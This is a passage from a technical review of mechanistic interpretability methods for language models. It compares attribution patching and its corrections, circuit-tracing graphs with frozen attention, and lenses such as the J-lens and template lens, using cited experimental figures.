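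Patching the whole residual stream makes a larger change than patching one head, so its large error is to be expected. Patching a single feature of a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that splits the stream into thousands of mostly inactive directions, makes a much smaller change. In GPT-2, the estimated and exact effects of these features had a correlation above 0.999 at both layers tested. Attribution patching is therefore most accurate for small components, which are also too numerous to patch one by one.

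### Which nonlinearity causes the error

Kramár and colleagues attribute much of the error in gradient estimates to the softmax immediately after a query or key, whereas Zhang and Wang conclude that most of it comes from the rest of the network and that local fixes cannot work. These findings are largely compatible, because the two studies patched different parts of the model. When Zhang and Wang patch a head's output, only later layers can introduce an error, because the output comes after that head's softmax.

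The neuron results from Kramár and colleagues also show that the adjacent nonlinearity can greatly affect the accuracy of gradient estimates. They note that patching a neuron before its activation function has the same effect on the model as patching it after. The gradient estimates differ because only the first has to approximate the activation function. The median error was 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it in Pythia-410M, and 35.4% before and 6.2% after in Pythia-2.8B. The samples of neurons were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. For these neurons, most of the error in the first estimate comes from the activation function, and a researcher can avoid it without extra computation by taking the gradient after the function.

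Zhang and Wang argue against local corrections partly because adding $\tfrac12 f''(z)\delta^2$ to a neuron's estimate produced errors above 750%. But their formula omits the gradient of $m$ with respect to the neuron's output, which the chain rule requires as a factor on $f''(z)$. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether a correctly scaled local correction would help.

Their comparison with the two repairs is also weaker than it looks. On Pythia-410M's heads, they report that the repairs lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.9% and the second-order correction lowered it to 1.0%. But the softmax repair is meant for queries and keys, which this test did not patch. They also describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas the published method blocks one whole layer at a time.

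### Flagging doubtful estimates

The reliability score is the second-order term divided by the first-order estimate, and is meant to show which estimates need correcting. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Of the flagged estimates, 36% were off by that much.

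By these figures, about 16% of all estimates had errors this large. A flagged estimate is roughly twice as likely as that to have such an error, while an unflagged one has only about a 3% chance. The score is therefore more useful for ruling out large errors than for identifying them. It was also much more accurate when the quarter of components with the smallest activation changes, or the quarter with the smallest true effects, was excluded.

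On the name-swap task, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest among 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would have missed it. Its reliability score of 1.32 is well above the threshold. The second-order correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, so the head would be selected for exact patching, although the corrected estimate is still only about half the true effect.

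On GPT-2's name-swap task, correcting only the heads flagged at a stricter threshold of 0.1 achieved 97% of the full correction's benefit with 28% of the compute. On Pythia-410M, correcting every component takes only about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching, because a single computation covers all components. However, this joint computation also picks up curvature between heads, which patching one head at a time does not involve. Per-head integrated gradients avoid this problem but need a separate path for each head. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per path take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and a single task takes about 25 days on one GPU.

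### Changing the gradient instead of adding steps

Other methods keep the cost near that of a single backward pass and change the rules for computing the gradient. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, start from a problem they call attention self-repair. Suppose a head attends to two positions that carry the same information. If we lower the attention score of one, the softmax moves its weight to the other, and the head's output hardly changes. The gradient is small for the same reason. If $s_k$ is the attention weight on position $k$ and $v_k$ is the effect of that position's value vector on the output, the gradient with respect to score $a_j$ is

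$$s_j\Big(v_j - \sum_k s_k v_k\Big).$$

When all the attended positions have the same $v$, the bracket is zero.

GIM leaves the forward pass unchanged but recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature for the backward pass. This spreads the attention weights more evenly, so positions with different values get more weight and the bracket moves away from zero. GIM also treats normalisation scales as constants and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations.

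A small example shows the effect of the temperature change. An attention head has scores of 4, 4 and 0 on three positions whose values contribute 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 0.991. The table compares the true drop in output with the drops predicted by the ordinary gradient and by the derivative at temperature 2, the setting Edin and colleagues use.

| Scores lowered from 4 to 0 | True drop | Ordinary gradient | Gradient at temperature 2 |
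|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.059 |
| First and second | 0.324 | 0.036 | 0.119 |

The higher temperature makes the prediction worse for one score and better for two. Whether this is an improvement depends on the test. Edin and colleagues remove the highest-ranked items cumulatively and average the drop in the model's output. On the question-answering dataset BoolQ, removing input tokens in GIM's order lowered the output of LLaMA-3.2 1B by 69% on average, compared with 18% for the ordinary gradient. For internal components of the same model, GIM did best in the early layers, while integrated gradients did slightly better in the middle and late ones.

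Zhang and Wang compare each score with the effect of patching one head alone, and by that standard GIM was significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. It raised the top-5 error from 18.1% to 54.7% on GPT-2's name-swap task, and from 53.2% to 71.4% on Llama-3.1-8B's factual task. We should expect this, because GIM is designed to give redundant components more credit than patching them individually does. The halving rule can instead make scores too small. If a patch changes only a value vector and the attention stays the same, the ordinary gradient of the head's output is exact and the halved one is half the right size. GIM did better in a smaller comparison over all of Pythia-410M's heads, where it lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.6%.

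Edin and colleagues defend the extra credit with Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. If two soldiers fire at once and either shot alone would have killed the prisoner, both are responsible, even though removing one bullet would not have saved him. They would give no credit to a backup component that starts contributing only after another one fails. This is a reasonable account of responsibility, but activation patching measures something different. They also don't establish that the better scores come from fixing self-repair, since a higher temperature changes the gradient in other ways too. The higher temperature sometimes made the results worse on Qwen-2.5 1.5B.

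*RelP* (2025) introduces relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in the attribution-patching formula with coefficients from relevance propagation. This older family of methods passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs by fixed rules. The R-lens applies the same idea to the Jacobian lens. In tests on 100 name-swap prompts and eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B, the new scores followed activation patching more closely than gradient-based scores did, mainly for the residual stream and MLP outputs. Ordinary gradients do badly for these large components, so the method seems to help where help is most needed. But the tests used Pearson correlation, which doesn't show whether the estimated effects are the right size.

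### Learning the errors from a few exact patches

If the errors follow a pattern, a few exact patches can reveal it. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses this idea in a method called Guided-AP. On a single prompt, the method exactly patches a small sample of neurons from one MLP layer, chosen to include large and small estimates equally. It then adds the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. If the sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, it adds 0.02. Adding the mean, 0.096, would make most of the estimates worse because of one outlier. The method uses the remaining exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

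With 256 exact patches per layer, this lowered the mean absolute error by 17% to 26% on Gemma-2-9B and by 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. The improvement depends on many neurons' errors having the same sign and on the sample being representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead calculated the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the mean absolute error almost doubled on two of the three Gemma tasks.

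The correction mostly improves the estimates of the many small effects. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction adds little for someone who only wants those. It is more useful to someone who needs accurate effect sizes across a whole layer.

Errors also recur from one prompt to the next. Zhang and colleagues measured attention heads' errors on a set of calibration prompts, then used them to correct each head's estimated average effect on new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, without any exact patches on the new prompts. On the name-swap task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. This may be because they measured only the heads with large estimates on each calibration prompt, and a head's error may be atypical when its estimate is unusually large. Such a correction helps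 only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size.

### From single components to circuits

Researchers usually want importance scores so they can find a circuit, a small part of the model that can do a task on its own. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores circuits of different sizes by how well they preserve the model's behaviour. One measure gives higher scores to circuits that perform the task well, and a circuit can score above 1 by leaving out parts of the model that hurt performance. A second measures how closely a circuit's behaviour matches the full model's, and its best score is zero.

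Zhang and Wang ran the benchmark on six combinations of model and task, scoring the connections between components instead of the components themselves. Their five-step correction beat attribution patching and integrated gradients on both measures in five of the six. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the name-swap task, where integrated gradients scored 3.29 on the performance measure, against 2.15 for the five-step correction and 1.28 for attribution patching. Attribution patching was best on the second measure, at 0.045 against 0.054 for both of the others. The five-step correction therefore did not produce the best circuit by either measure, even though it had cut the top-5 error for individual heads from 16.5% to 6.6% on the same model and task.

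One reason may be that the benchmark's version of integrated gradients moves all components along their paths together. It therefore needs only one pass per step, however many components there are, and its scores include the components' effects on one another. Including these effects makes the scores less accurate for patches made one at a time, but removing everything outside a circuit also changes many components at once.

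*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in the benchmark's 2025 competition, combining several methods worked particularly well for finding circuits, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. These results also suggest that better gradients are not the only way to improve circuit finding.

### What activation patching itself measures

All these comparisons treat activation patching as the correct answer. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that a patch measures more than the effect of one component. Let $m$ be the component and $b$ everything that bypasses it, including the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. Write $Y_{mb}$ for the output, with 1 for values from the original prompt and 0 for values from the altered one. Patching into the original run then measures the effect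 of removal, and patching into the altered run measures the effect of restoration:

$$\text{removal} = Y_{11} - Y_{01}, \qquad \text{restoration} = Y_{10} - Y_{00}.$$

The difference between the two effects is the interaction,

$$Y_{11} - Y_{01} - Y_{10} + Y_{00}.$$

If the output needs both inputs, so that $Y = mb$, removal has an effect of 1 and restoration has an effect of 0. If either input is enough, so that $Y = m + b - mb$, removal has an effect of 0 and restoration has an effect of 1. Both functions are linear in $m$ when $b$ is fixed, so attribution patching computes all four effects exactly, but in each case removal and restoration still disagree about whether the component matters.

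For a smooth function, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction equals $\delta_m^\top \bar H\,\delta_b$, where $\delta_m$ and $\delta_b$ are the changes in the component and in its bypass, and $\bar H$ is an average of the output's second derivatives. The leading error of attribution patching, $\tfrac12\delta_m^\top H\delta_m$, also depends on second derivatives but involves only the change in the component. Adding that term brings the estimate closer to the patch's measured effect, which includes the interaction.

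How much this matters depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by removal and by restoration, using exact patches throughout. In GPT-2 Small, the two rankings correlated at 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. Swapping the two names in the name-swap task gave 0.919, but replacing them with three unrelated names gave 0.509. With unrelated names, the correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. On the year task in GPT-2 XL, it was 0.10. The close agreement for swapped names is reassuring for Zhang and Wang's name-swap results on GPT-2, but we can't assume similar agreement for other models or tasks.

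A head's rank can differ greatly between restoration and removal. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small copies the correct name to the output. With three unrelated names in the altered prompt, restoring this head raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Removing it lowers the difference by only 0.294, which ranks it 12th, because the interaction is −2.281. Ranking by restoration, however, misses most of the nine heads that detect repeated names, because the altered prompt contains no repeated name. Ranking by removal puts all nine in the top 26.

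Some benchmarks use compiled transformers because their circuits are known in advance, but these models rarely show the problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component or input in 99 of 129 such programs. A method can therefore do well on these benchmarks without being tested on the interactions that occur in trained language models.

Interactions between groups of heads make it even harder to add up individual scores. Earlier manual work had identified 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small as the circuit for the name-swap task. Patching those 26 with activations from the altered prompt lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while patching all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. Patching the other 118 heads lowered the difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been patched. This means that the 118 heads,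 as a group, push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit is patched, although they favour the correct name while it is intact.

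## What is lost when attention is held fixed or left out

Attribution patching estimates how a patch changes the attention weights, although saturation can make that estimate poor. Many methods for tracing circuits instead treat the weights as constants. This makes attention exactly linear, but the resulting map doesn't show why the model attended where it did.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

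Elhage and colleagues separate what a head copies, which depends on $W_O W_V$, from where it attends, which depends on its scores. Up to a scaling factor, the score of position $j$ for a query at position $i$ is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j.$$

If the streams change by $\Delta x$ and the attention weights change by $\Delta A$ as a result, the head's output at position $i$ changes by

$$\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V\,\Delta x_j \;+\; \sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\,(x_j + \Delta x_j).$$

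Freezing the attention weights keeps the first sum and drops the second, which contains all of the query position stream's influence on the weights at every earlier position.

In small two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads, called induction heads, that depend heavily on this missing part. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model should continue with "Sally". A first-layer head copies information about each token to the next position, so the stream at "Sally" also records that the previous token was "Aunt". In the second layer, the induction head's query at the second "Aunt" matches this record, so the head attends to "Sally" and copies it to the output. Induction heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, so they don't need to have learned that "Sally" often follows "Aunt".

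Suppose the second-layer head has a score of 4 on "Sally" with the match and 0 without it. The only other position has a score of 2 and contributes nothing to the output. Full attention to "Sally" would add 5 to the "Sally" logit. With the match, the attention weight is 0.881 and the head adds 4.40. Without it, the weight is 0.119 and the head adds 0.60.

| Removed component | True change in logit | Ordinary gradient | Frozen attention |
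|---|---|---|---|
| The copied token's value | −4.40 | −4.40 | −4.40 |
| The match with the earlier "Aunt" | −3.81 | −2.10 | 0 |

The frozen map gives the copied token's effect exactly, but it assigns no effect to the match that selected the token. The ordinary gradient underestimates the match's effect by almost half, but a researcher using it would still see that the match matters.

### How attribution graphs are built

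Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combine frozen attention with a learned replacement for the MLPs. Their attribution graphs show how a model's internal features contribute to one output on one prompt. The construction has five steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the MLP outputs from the residual stream. Each of its units, called features, reads the stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training penalises having many active features, which tends to make individual features easier to interpret.
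2. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and normalisation denominators, which then become constants.
3. At each layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. On this prompt, the new model then matches the original's activations and logits exactly.
4. Compute the direct effect of each active feature $s$ on each later feature $t$. This edge is $A_{s\to t} = a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the derivative of $t$'s input with respect to $a_s$. The derivative treats the MLP outputs as constants too, so it covers only paths through attention and the residual stream.
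5. Prune the graph. The default settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges, so the graph is linear except that a feature stays at zero when its input is below a threshold. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used the fact that transcoders and the copying part of attention form a strictly linear graph for a given model input.

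The construction guarantees the exact match in step 3, as it does for the detached Jacobian. Without the error terms and frozen quantities, errors build up across layers, and the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model gave the same top token as the original model on only 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded easy prompts, on which the original model was more than 80% confident.

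The graphs are informative when most of the computation happens in the MLPs. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph for this prompt shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letters. "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect it acts mainly by changing attention patterns.

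For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has strong edges from "Sally" to the output but does not show why the model attended to "Sally". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" in the list of options but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

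### Do the graphs predict the model's response?

To test the graphs, the researchers removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features. The graph's influence score for two features adds up the strengths of all paths between them. These scores have no sign, so the researchers compared them with the absolute size of each effect and found a Spearman correlation of 0.72. This shows that the graphs rank strong influences above weak ones fairly well, but not that they predict whether one feature raises or lowers another, or by how much.

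A second test made the same change at one token position in both the original model and its linearised replacement, then compared the resulting changes at each later layer. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent with the replacement's change having the right length but pointing about 37 degrees away from the original model's.

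The agreement in direction worsened gradually over further layers, but the errors in size could become catastrophic, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the fixed normalisation denominators, which don't grow when a change makes the residual stream vector longer.

These perturbation tests also kept attention fixed in the original model, so they measure errors from the transcoder and the fixed denominators, but not from freezing attention. The paper also notes that, under frozen attention, interventions are almost certain to confirm the direct edges. Such a test is informative only about whether later knock-on effects follow the graph. The method can therefore do well on these tests and still have a large error on the "Aunt Sally" prompt, where the model's answer depends on the attention weights.

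### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

A follow-up by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recovers part of what the graphs leave out. An attention score is linear in the stream at the query position and also linear in the stream at the key position. If the two streams are sums of features, $x_i = \sum_p a_p f_p$ and $x_j = \sum_q b_q g_q$, then

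$$s_{ij} = \sum_{p,q} a_p b_q\, f_p^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_q.$$

Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features to the score. There are also terms for biases and for whatever part of the stream the features don't reconstruct. With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 pairs, so the researchers rank them by size.

They also calculate how much each attention head contributes to each edge of the graph. This is difficult with transcoders, because the number of paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore use sparse autoencoder features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. But edges through MLPs now require gradients of nonlinear functions, which may be valid only close to the original activations.

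For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the largest pairs suggest that the important heads favour names in general, and names of aunts and uncles in particular. An earlier set of heads moves information from "Aunt" to "Sally", mainly by matching features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the important heads, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

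This experiment is also one of the few to indicate how freezing attention changes the effect of an intervention. The researchers had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get the effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They attribute the difference to later heads compensating, when they are not frozen, by attending to "Sally" after the first ones stop. If so, an experiment with frozen attention overstates how much the model depends on the heads being changed.

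In another example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The original type of graph showed strong input from the "banana" token in both cases, but not how the colour changed the answer. The new analysis found one set of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set that does so when it doesn't. The colour therefore affects the answer by determining which heads carry information from "banana". Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

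For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attend to options that have "correct answer" features. But the method could not fully explain how the model computes those features, because error terms obscured the inputs they receive from other tokens.

The method explains attention scores rather than attention weights, which also depend on the scores at other positions. In the induction example, raising the other position's score from 2 to 4 would lower the weight on "Sally" from 0.88 to 0.50 without changing any term in the score for "Sally". Finding such competition still takes manual inspection. The evidence so far consists of case studies on a few prompts in one model, with no overall measure of accuracy.

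In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked for low-dimensional subspaces in which queries and keys align, instead of listing pairs of features. In language models, they found subspaces for semantic categories and for binding, which links items that belong together.

### Approximating a layer one token at a time

Leaving out other positions altogether is a more drastic simplification. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, measures how well a function of one token's activation can predict that token's activation after the next layer. For each activation, Yoo finds 64 similar ones from other texts and fits a linear map from their values before the layer to their values after it. The map can differ from one activation to the next, but it never uses the other tokens in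 the prompt as input. Whatever it fails to predict is the remainder:

$$h_{\ell+1} = T(h_\ell) + r(h_\ell).$$

Yoo then replaced the real $h_{\ell+1}$ with $T(h_\ell)$, ran the remaining layers and measured the KL divergence from the original output. The experiment covered seven models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, including two Mamba models, which carry information between tokens without attention. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the relative size of the remainder and the change in output.

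| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.32 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.84 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.88 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.61 |
| Mamba-370M | 0.87 |

Yoo concludes that functionally important computation is concentrated in the remainder. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because larger errors of any kind in an activation usually change the output more. The experiments don't include a comparison with random errors of the same size, which would show whether the remainder is special. Yoo also finds that the remainder points in a different direction from the predicted update. This is partly expected, since least-squares fitting tends to leave errors uncorrelated with the prediction.

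The remainder also isn't a measure of attention, because it includes nonlinear effects within a single token that the linear map misses, as Yoo points out, and it appears in the Mamba models too, which have no attention. It can also omit some of what attention usually contributes, because similar activations often come from similar contexts and the fitted map can capture that part.

The correlation was also weakest for large errors, where a warning would be most useful. In a comparison that grouped cases by error size, it was 0.80 for small errors, 0.59 for medium ones and 0.06 for large ones. When small neural networks replaced the linear maps, the correlation in the large-error group was 0.53, and the average change in output was about a third as large. Some of what the linear maps missed was therefore nonlinear computation on the token itself.

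### How later layers respond to the same feature

A single linear map can hide differences between the later layers even when attention is not frozen. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) takes the direction that a sparse autoencoder feature adds to the residual stream and multiplies it by the Jacobian of the real later layers, including the attention blocks. It then averages the result over a sample of text and unembeds it to get a list of tokens that the feature should promote.

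One way to check the list is to strengthen the feature in the running model and record the 25 tokens that rise most in the ranking. In GPT-2 Small, the top 25 tokens from Query Lens included 15.2% of these on average, compared with 12.6% for the logit lens and 12.0% for the tuned lens. In Gemma-3-1B, the figures were 9.3%, 7.8% and 7.8%. Including the later layers' responses helps, but the list still misses most of the tokens the feature promotes.

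Lee, Bang and colleagues computed how each later layer of GPT-2 Small responds to a small increase in a feature. They did this for 1,000 features from each source layer, then fitted a rank-64 linear map from features to responses for each of the 66 pairs of source and later layers. Maps to the same later layer had similar output subspaces, even when the features came from different source layers. The subspaces overlapped much less between different later layers, and the overlap shrank as those layers got further apart.

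The paper interprets this as evidence that each layer reads features through its own low-dimensional subspace. However, the comparison used the column spaces of the fitted maps, which contain the responses a layer writes, while the directions it reads from are in the row spaces. The experiment therefore shows that layers write different responses to the same features, but it doesn't directly test whether they read different parts of them. The researchers also assumed the low dimension by fixing the rank at 64 in advance.

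A feature's effect also varies across contexts. For the 26-layer Gemma-3-1B, the paper compares the full Jacobian with a simpler version that includes the direct path and the response of each later attention or MLP block, but not the effects of one block's response on another. Relative variance is the share of the resulting vector's mean squared length that comes from variation between contexts.

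| Feature's layer | Logit lens score | Simpler version: score | Full Jacobian: score | Simpler version: relative variance | Full Jacobian: relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 0.13 | 0.20 |

At layer 7, a relative variance of 0.89 means the average vector is about a third as long as a typical vector from a single context. Averaging therefore loses most of what the full Jacobian predicts in a particular context. Adding the interactions between blocks almost triples the relative variance at this layer without improving the score. At layer 22, the logit lens does better than both alternatives, but the differences are small for a sample of 100 features per layer.

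## Recovering concepts the model is known to compute on the way

If a researcher knows which step a model must take to reach an answer, they can check whether a lens shows that step. The Jacobian lens does best on this test, though it came last at predicting the model's output. The test assumes that the model takes the expected step, and the reasons for assuming this vary with the kind of prompt.

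### Six sets of prompts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses six sets of prompts. Each prompt has an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The table gives one example of each type. Most of the examples come from later prompts that follow the same pattern.

| Set | Example | Concept to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | The colour of the fourth planet from the Sun | Mars |
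| Multilingual | The opposite of "grande", asked in Spanish | small |
| Order of operations | (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | 21 |
| Association | Strangers photograph a woman who is buying groceries | fame |
| Poetry | A couplet whose first line ends in "fog" | dog, as the planned rhyme |
| Typo | A sentence containing "resturant" | restaurant |

For each prompt, the researchers chose one token position and applied each lens there. An intermediate counts as recovered at $k$ if it is among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and pass@$k$ is the fraction of intermediates recovered. Each lens's overall score is the area under the curve of pass@$k$ against $\log k$, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. If $k$ ran from 1 to 100, a lens that always ranked it tenth would score 0.5.

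The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on the multi-hop and association sets and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry sets, where the next token is a full stop or a line break.

Accepting a hit at any layer makes the test easier, but a lens is still unlikely to pass by luck. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ten random tokens at each of 25 layers would include the right word at most 0.25% of the time. A bigger weakness is that the score doesn't account for the other tokens on the list. A lens that ranked "Venus" and "Jupiter" above "Mars" at every layer would still be credited with recovering "Mars" at $k = 3$.

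The sets also differ in how sure we can be that the model computes the intermediate concept. A model that gets the arithmetic right has probably computed 21, although it could have multiplied out the bracket instead. "Fame" is only the researchers' summary of a passage, and predicting a full stop doesn't require it. The review that Anthropic invited points out a different problem with the multilingual set. Words with the same meaning in two languages probably have similar unembedding vectors, and the English ones may be longer because English is more common. Longer vectors produce more extreme scores, so English words could top the list even if the model doesn't favour English internally.

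The order in which concepts appear is stronger evidence that the lens recovers steps of the computation. For the arithmetic prompt in the table, the Anthropic researchers tracked the J-lens ranks of 21, 42 and 49 in Claude Opus 4.5, numbering layers by percentage of depth. All three numbers were absent for roughly the first third of the model, then rose together, and separated around layer 71. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 got there only in the final layers. If the lens merely listed numbers associated with the prompt, we would not expect them to peak in the order of the calculation.

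### Why the tuned lens skips Mars

The three lenses gave different sequences in Sonnet 4.5 on a multi-hop prompt whose intermediate concept is Mars and whose answer is red. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" over the same upper layers, but below layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" ranked lower at some layers.

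An affine map can get to "red" so early by adding two clues. Suppose the activation has one component for "the question is about a colour" and another for Mars. The map can use the first to add 4 to the score of every colour word, and the second to add 2 to "red" and 3 to "Mars". "Red" then scores 6, the other colours 4, and "Mars" 3, even though the model may not have combined the two clues by that depth. Training favours this shortcut because the model's output after such a question is a colour and almost never a planet.

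The prompt sets exclude any intermediate that is also the predicted output, so a lens that correctly shows the output is bound to do badly. A fairer test of regression would be to train an affine map to predict the J-lens's target, the average final stream at the current and later positions, and run it on the same prompts. The comparison does not include this test.

### Concepts that take more than one token

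All the intermediates in the six sets are single tokens, so the scores don't reflect the lenses' inability to name concepts that take more than one token. Even a number such as 22 takes more than one if the model's tokeniser splits numbers into digits. But Qwen3.6 27B's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases. When the review's author and two collaborators fitted a J-lens to that model, they found tokens for "what does it mean" after ambiguous lines of text. An English vocabulary might have no single token for that idea.

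The Anthropic paper proposes the template lens as a partial remedy. For each of about 12,700 common words $w$, Claude writes short passages that $w$ would naturally continue, without using the word. The researchers run the model on these passages and average the activations at the last position, which gives a mean $\mu_w$. The vector for the word is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

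where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Subtracting $\mu$ removes what the passages have in common, and the inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. The dot product of $t_w$ with an activation is the word's score.

On 126 multi-hop prompts with intermediates of one to four tokens, the template lens put the right word in its top ten about equally often at every length, while the J-lens's success rate fell sharply as the word got longer. Averaging the J-lens scores of a word's tokens did not help. The two lenses performed about equally well on single-token intermediates.

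The template vector comes from contexts in which the model is about to output the word, so computing it is a kind of regression on the output. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early. A few words also ranked high on many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant, and the researchers removed them.

The template lens's vocabulary has to be fixed in advance, and Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, measured how much this matters. They ran 2,400 prompts they had written on five open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. In one, the model has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon" and the intermediate concept is "black hole". Even with 38,400 entries, the lens's list contained only 25.7% of the intermediates, and the lens ranked 19.9–23.5% of them in its top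 ten, depending on the model. When the researchers added the right concept to the list, the share in the top ten rose to 67.5–80.8%.

Gong and colleagues' alternative, Concept Lens, makes a new list of candidate concepts for each prompt. It takes high-ranking J-lens tokens such as "black" and has the model complete each one into a concept while seeing the original prompt. It then derives a vector for each candidate and ranks the candidates by comparing these vectors with the activation. The right concept ranked in the top ten for 23.1% to 46.5% of prompts. Because the model sees the prompt, it might propose "black hole" by solving the puzzle again, whatever the activation contains. Only the comparison with the activation guards against this. When Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and swapped in the activation from a paired prompt, the ranking shifted towards the other prompt's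 concept, which shows that the scores depend on the activation.

### Changing one part of the J-lens

The Anthropic researchers repeated the recovery test with different versions of the J-lens. They describe the results as fairly consistent.

| Part of the recipe | Alternative tried | Effect on recovery in Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Target layer | Last layer instead of the one before it | Slightly worse |
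| Attention | Weights held fixed in the backward pass | Little change |
| Combining prompts | Median instead of mean | Mean slightly better |
| Number of prompts | 1 to 1,000 | Modest gains beyond 10 |
| Positions | Leave out the first few, or those before punctuation | No meaningful gain |

Freezing attention makes little difference to the J-lens, although attribution graphs lose a lot by it. This may be because the J-lens averages over contexts. Whether a change in an activation shifts attention to "Sally" or to some other word depends on the prompt, so much of this effect may cancel in the average even when attention isn't frozen.

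The small number of prompts needed is less surprising because a single sequence of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of starting and later positions. The review judges even the one-prompt lens respectable. It also reports fitting a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on four prompts, which took about an hour on eight GPUs. That lens seemed to do reasonably well, although the check was not thorough.

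Leaving out the first positions of each sequence made no meaningful difference in Sonnet, but it did in *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2*, which used a different model and a different measure. Activations at the first few positions can be unusually large, which is why the Qwen3.6 replication left out four positions. The choice is therefore worth checking for each new model.

### How much future tokens contribute

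The choice of target positions is more disputed. The invited review attributes most of the J-lens's advantage to its use of future positions, because versions restricted to the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens in the recovery test.

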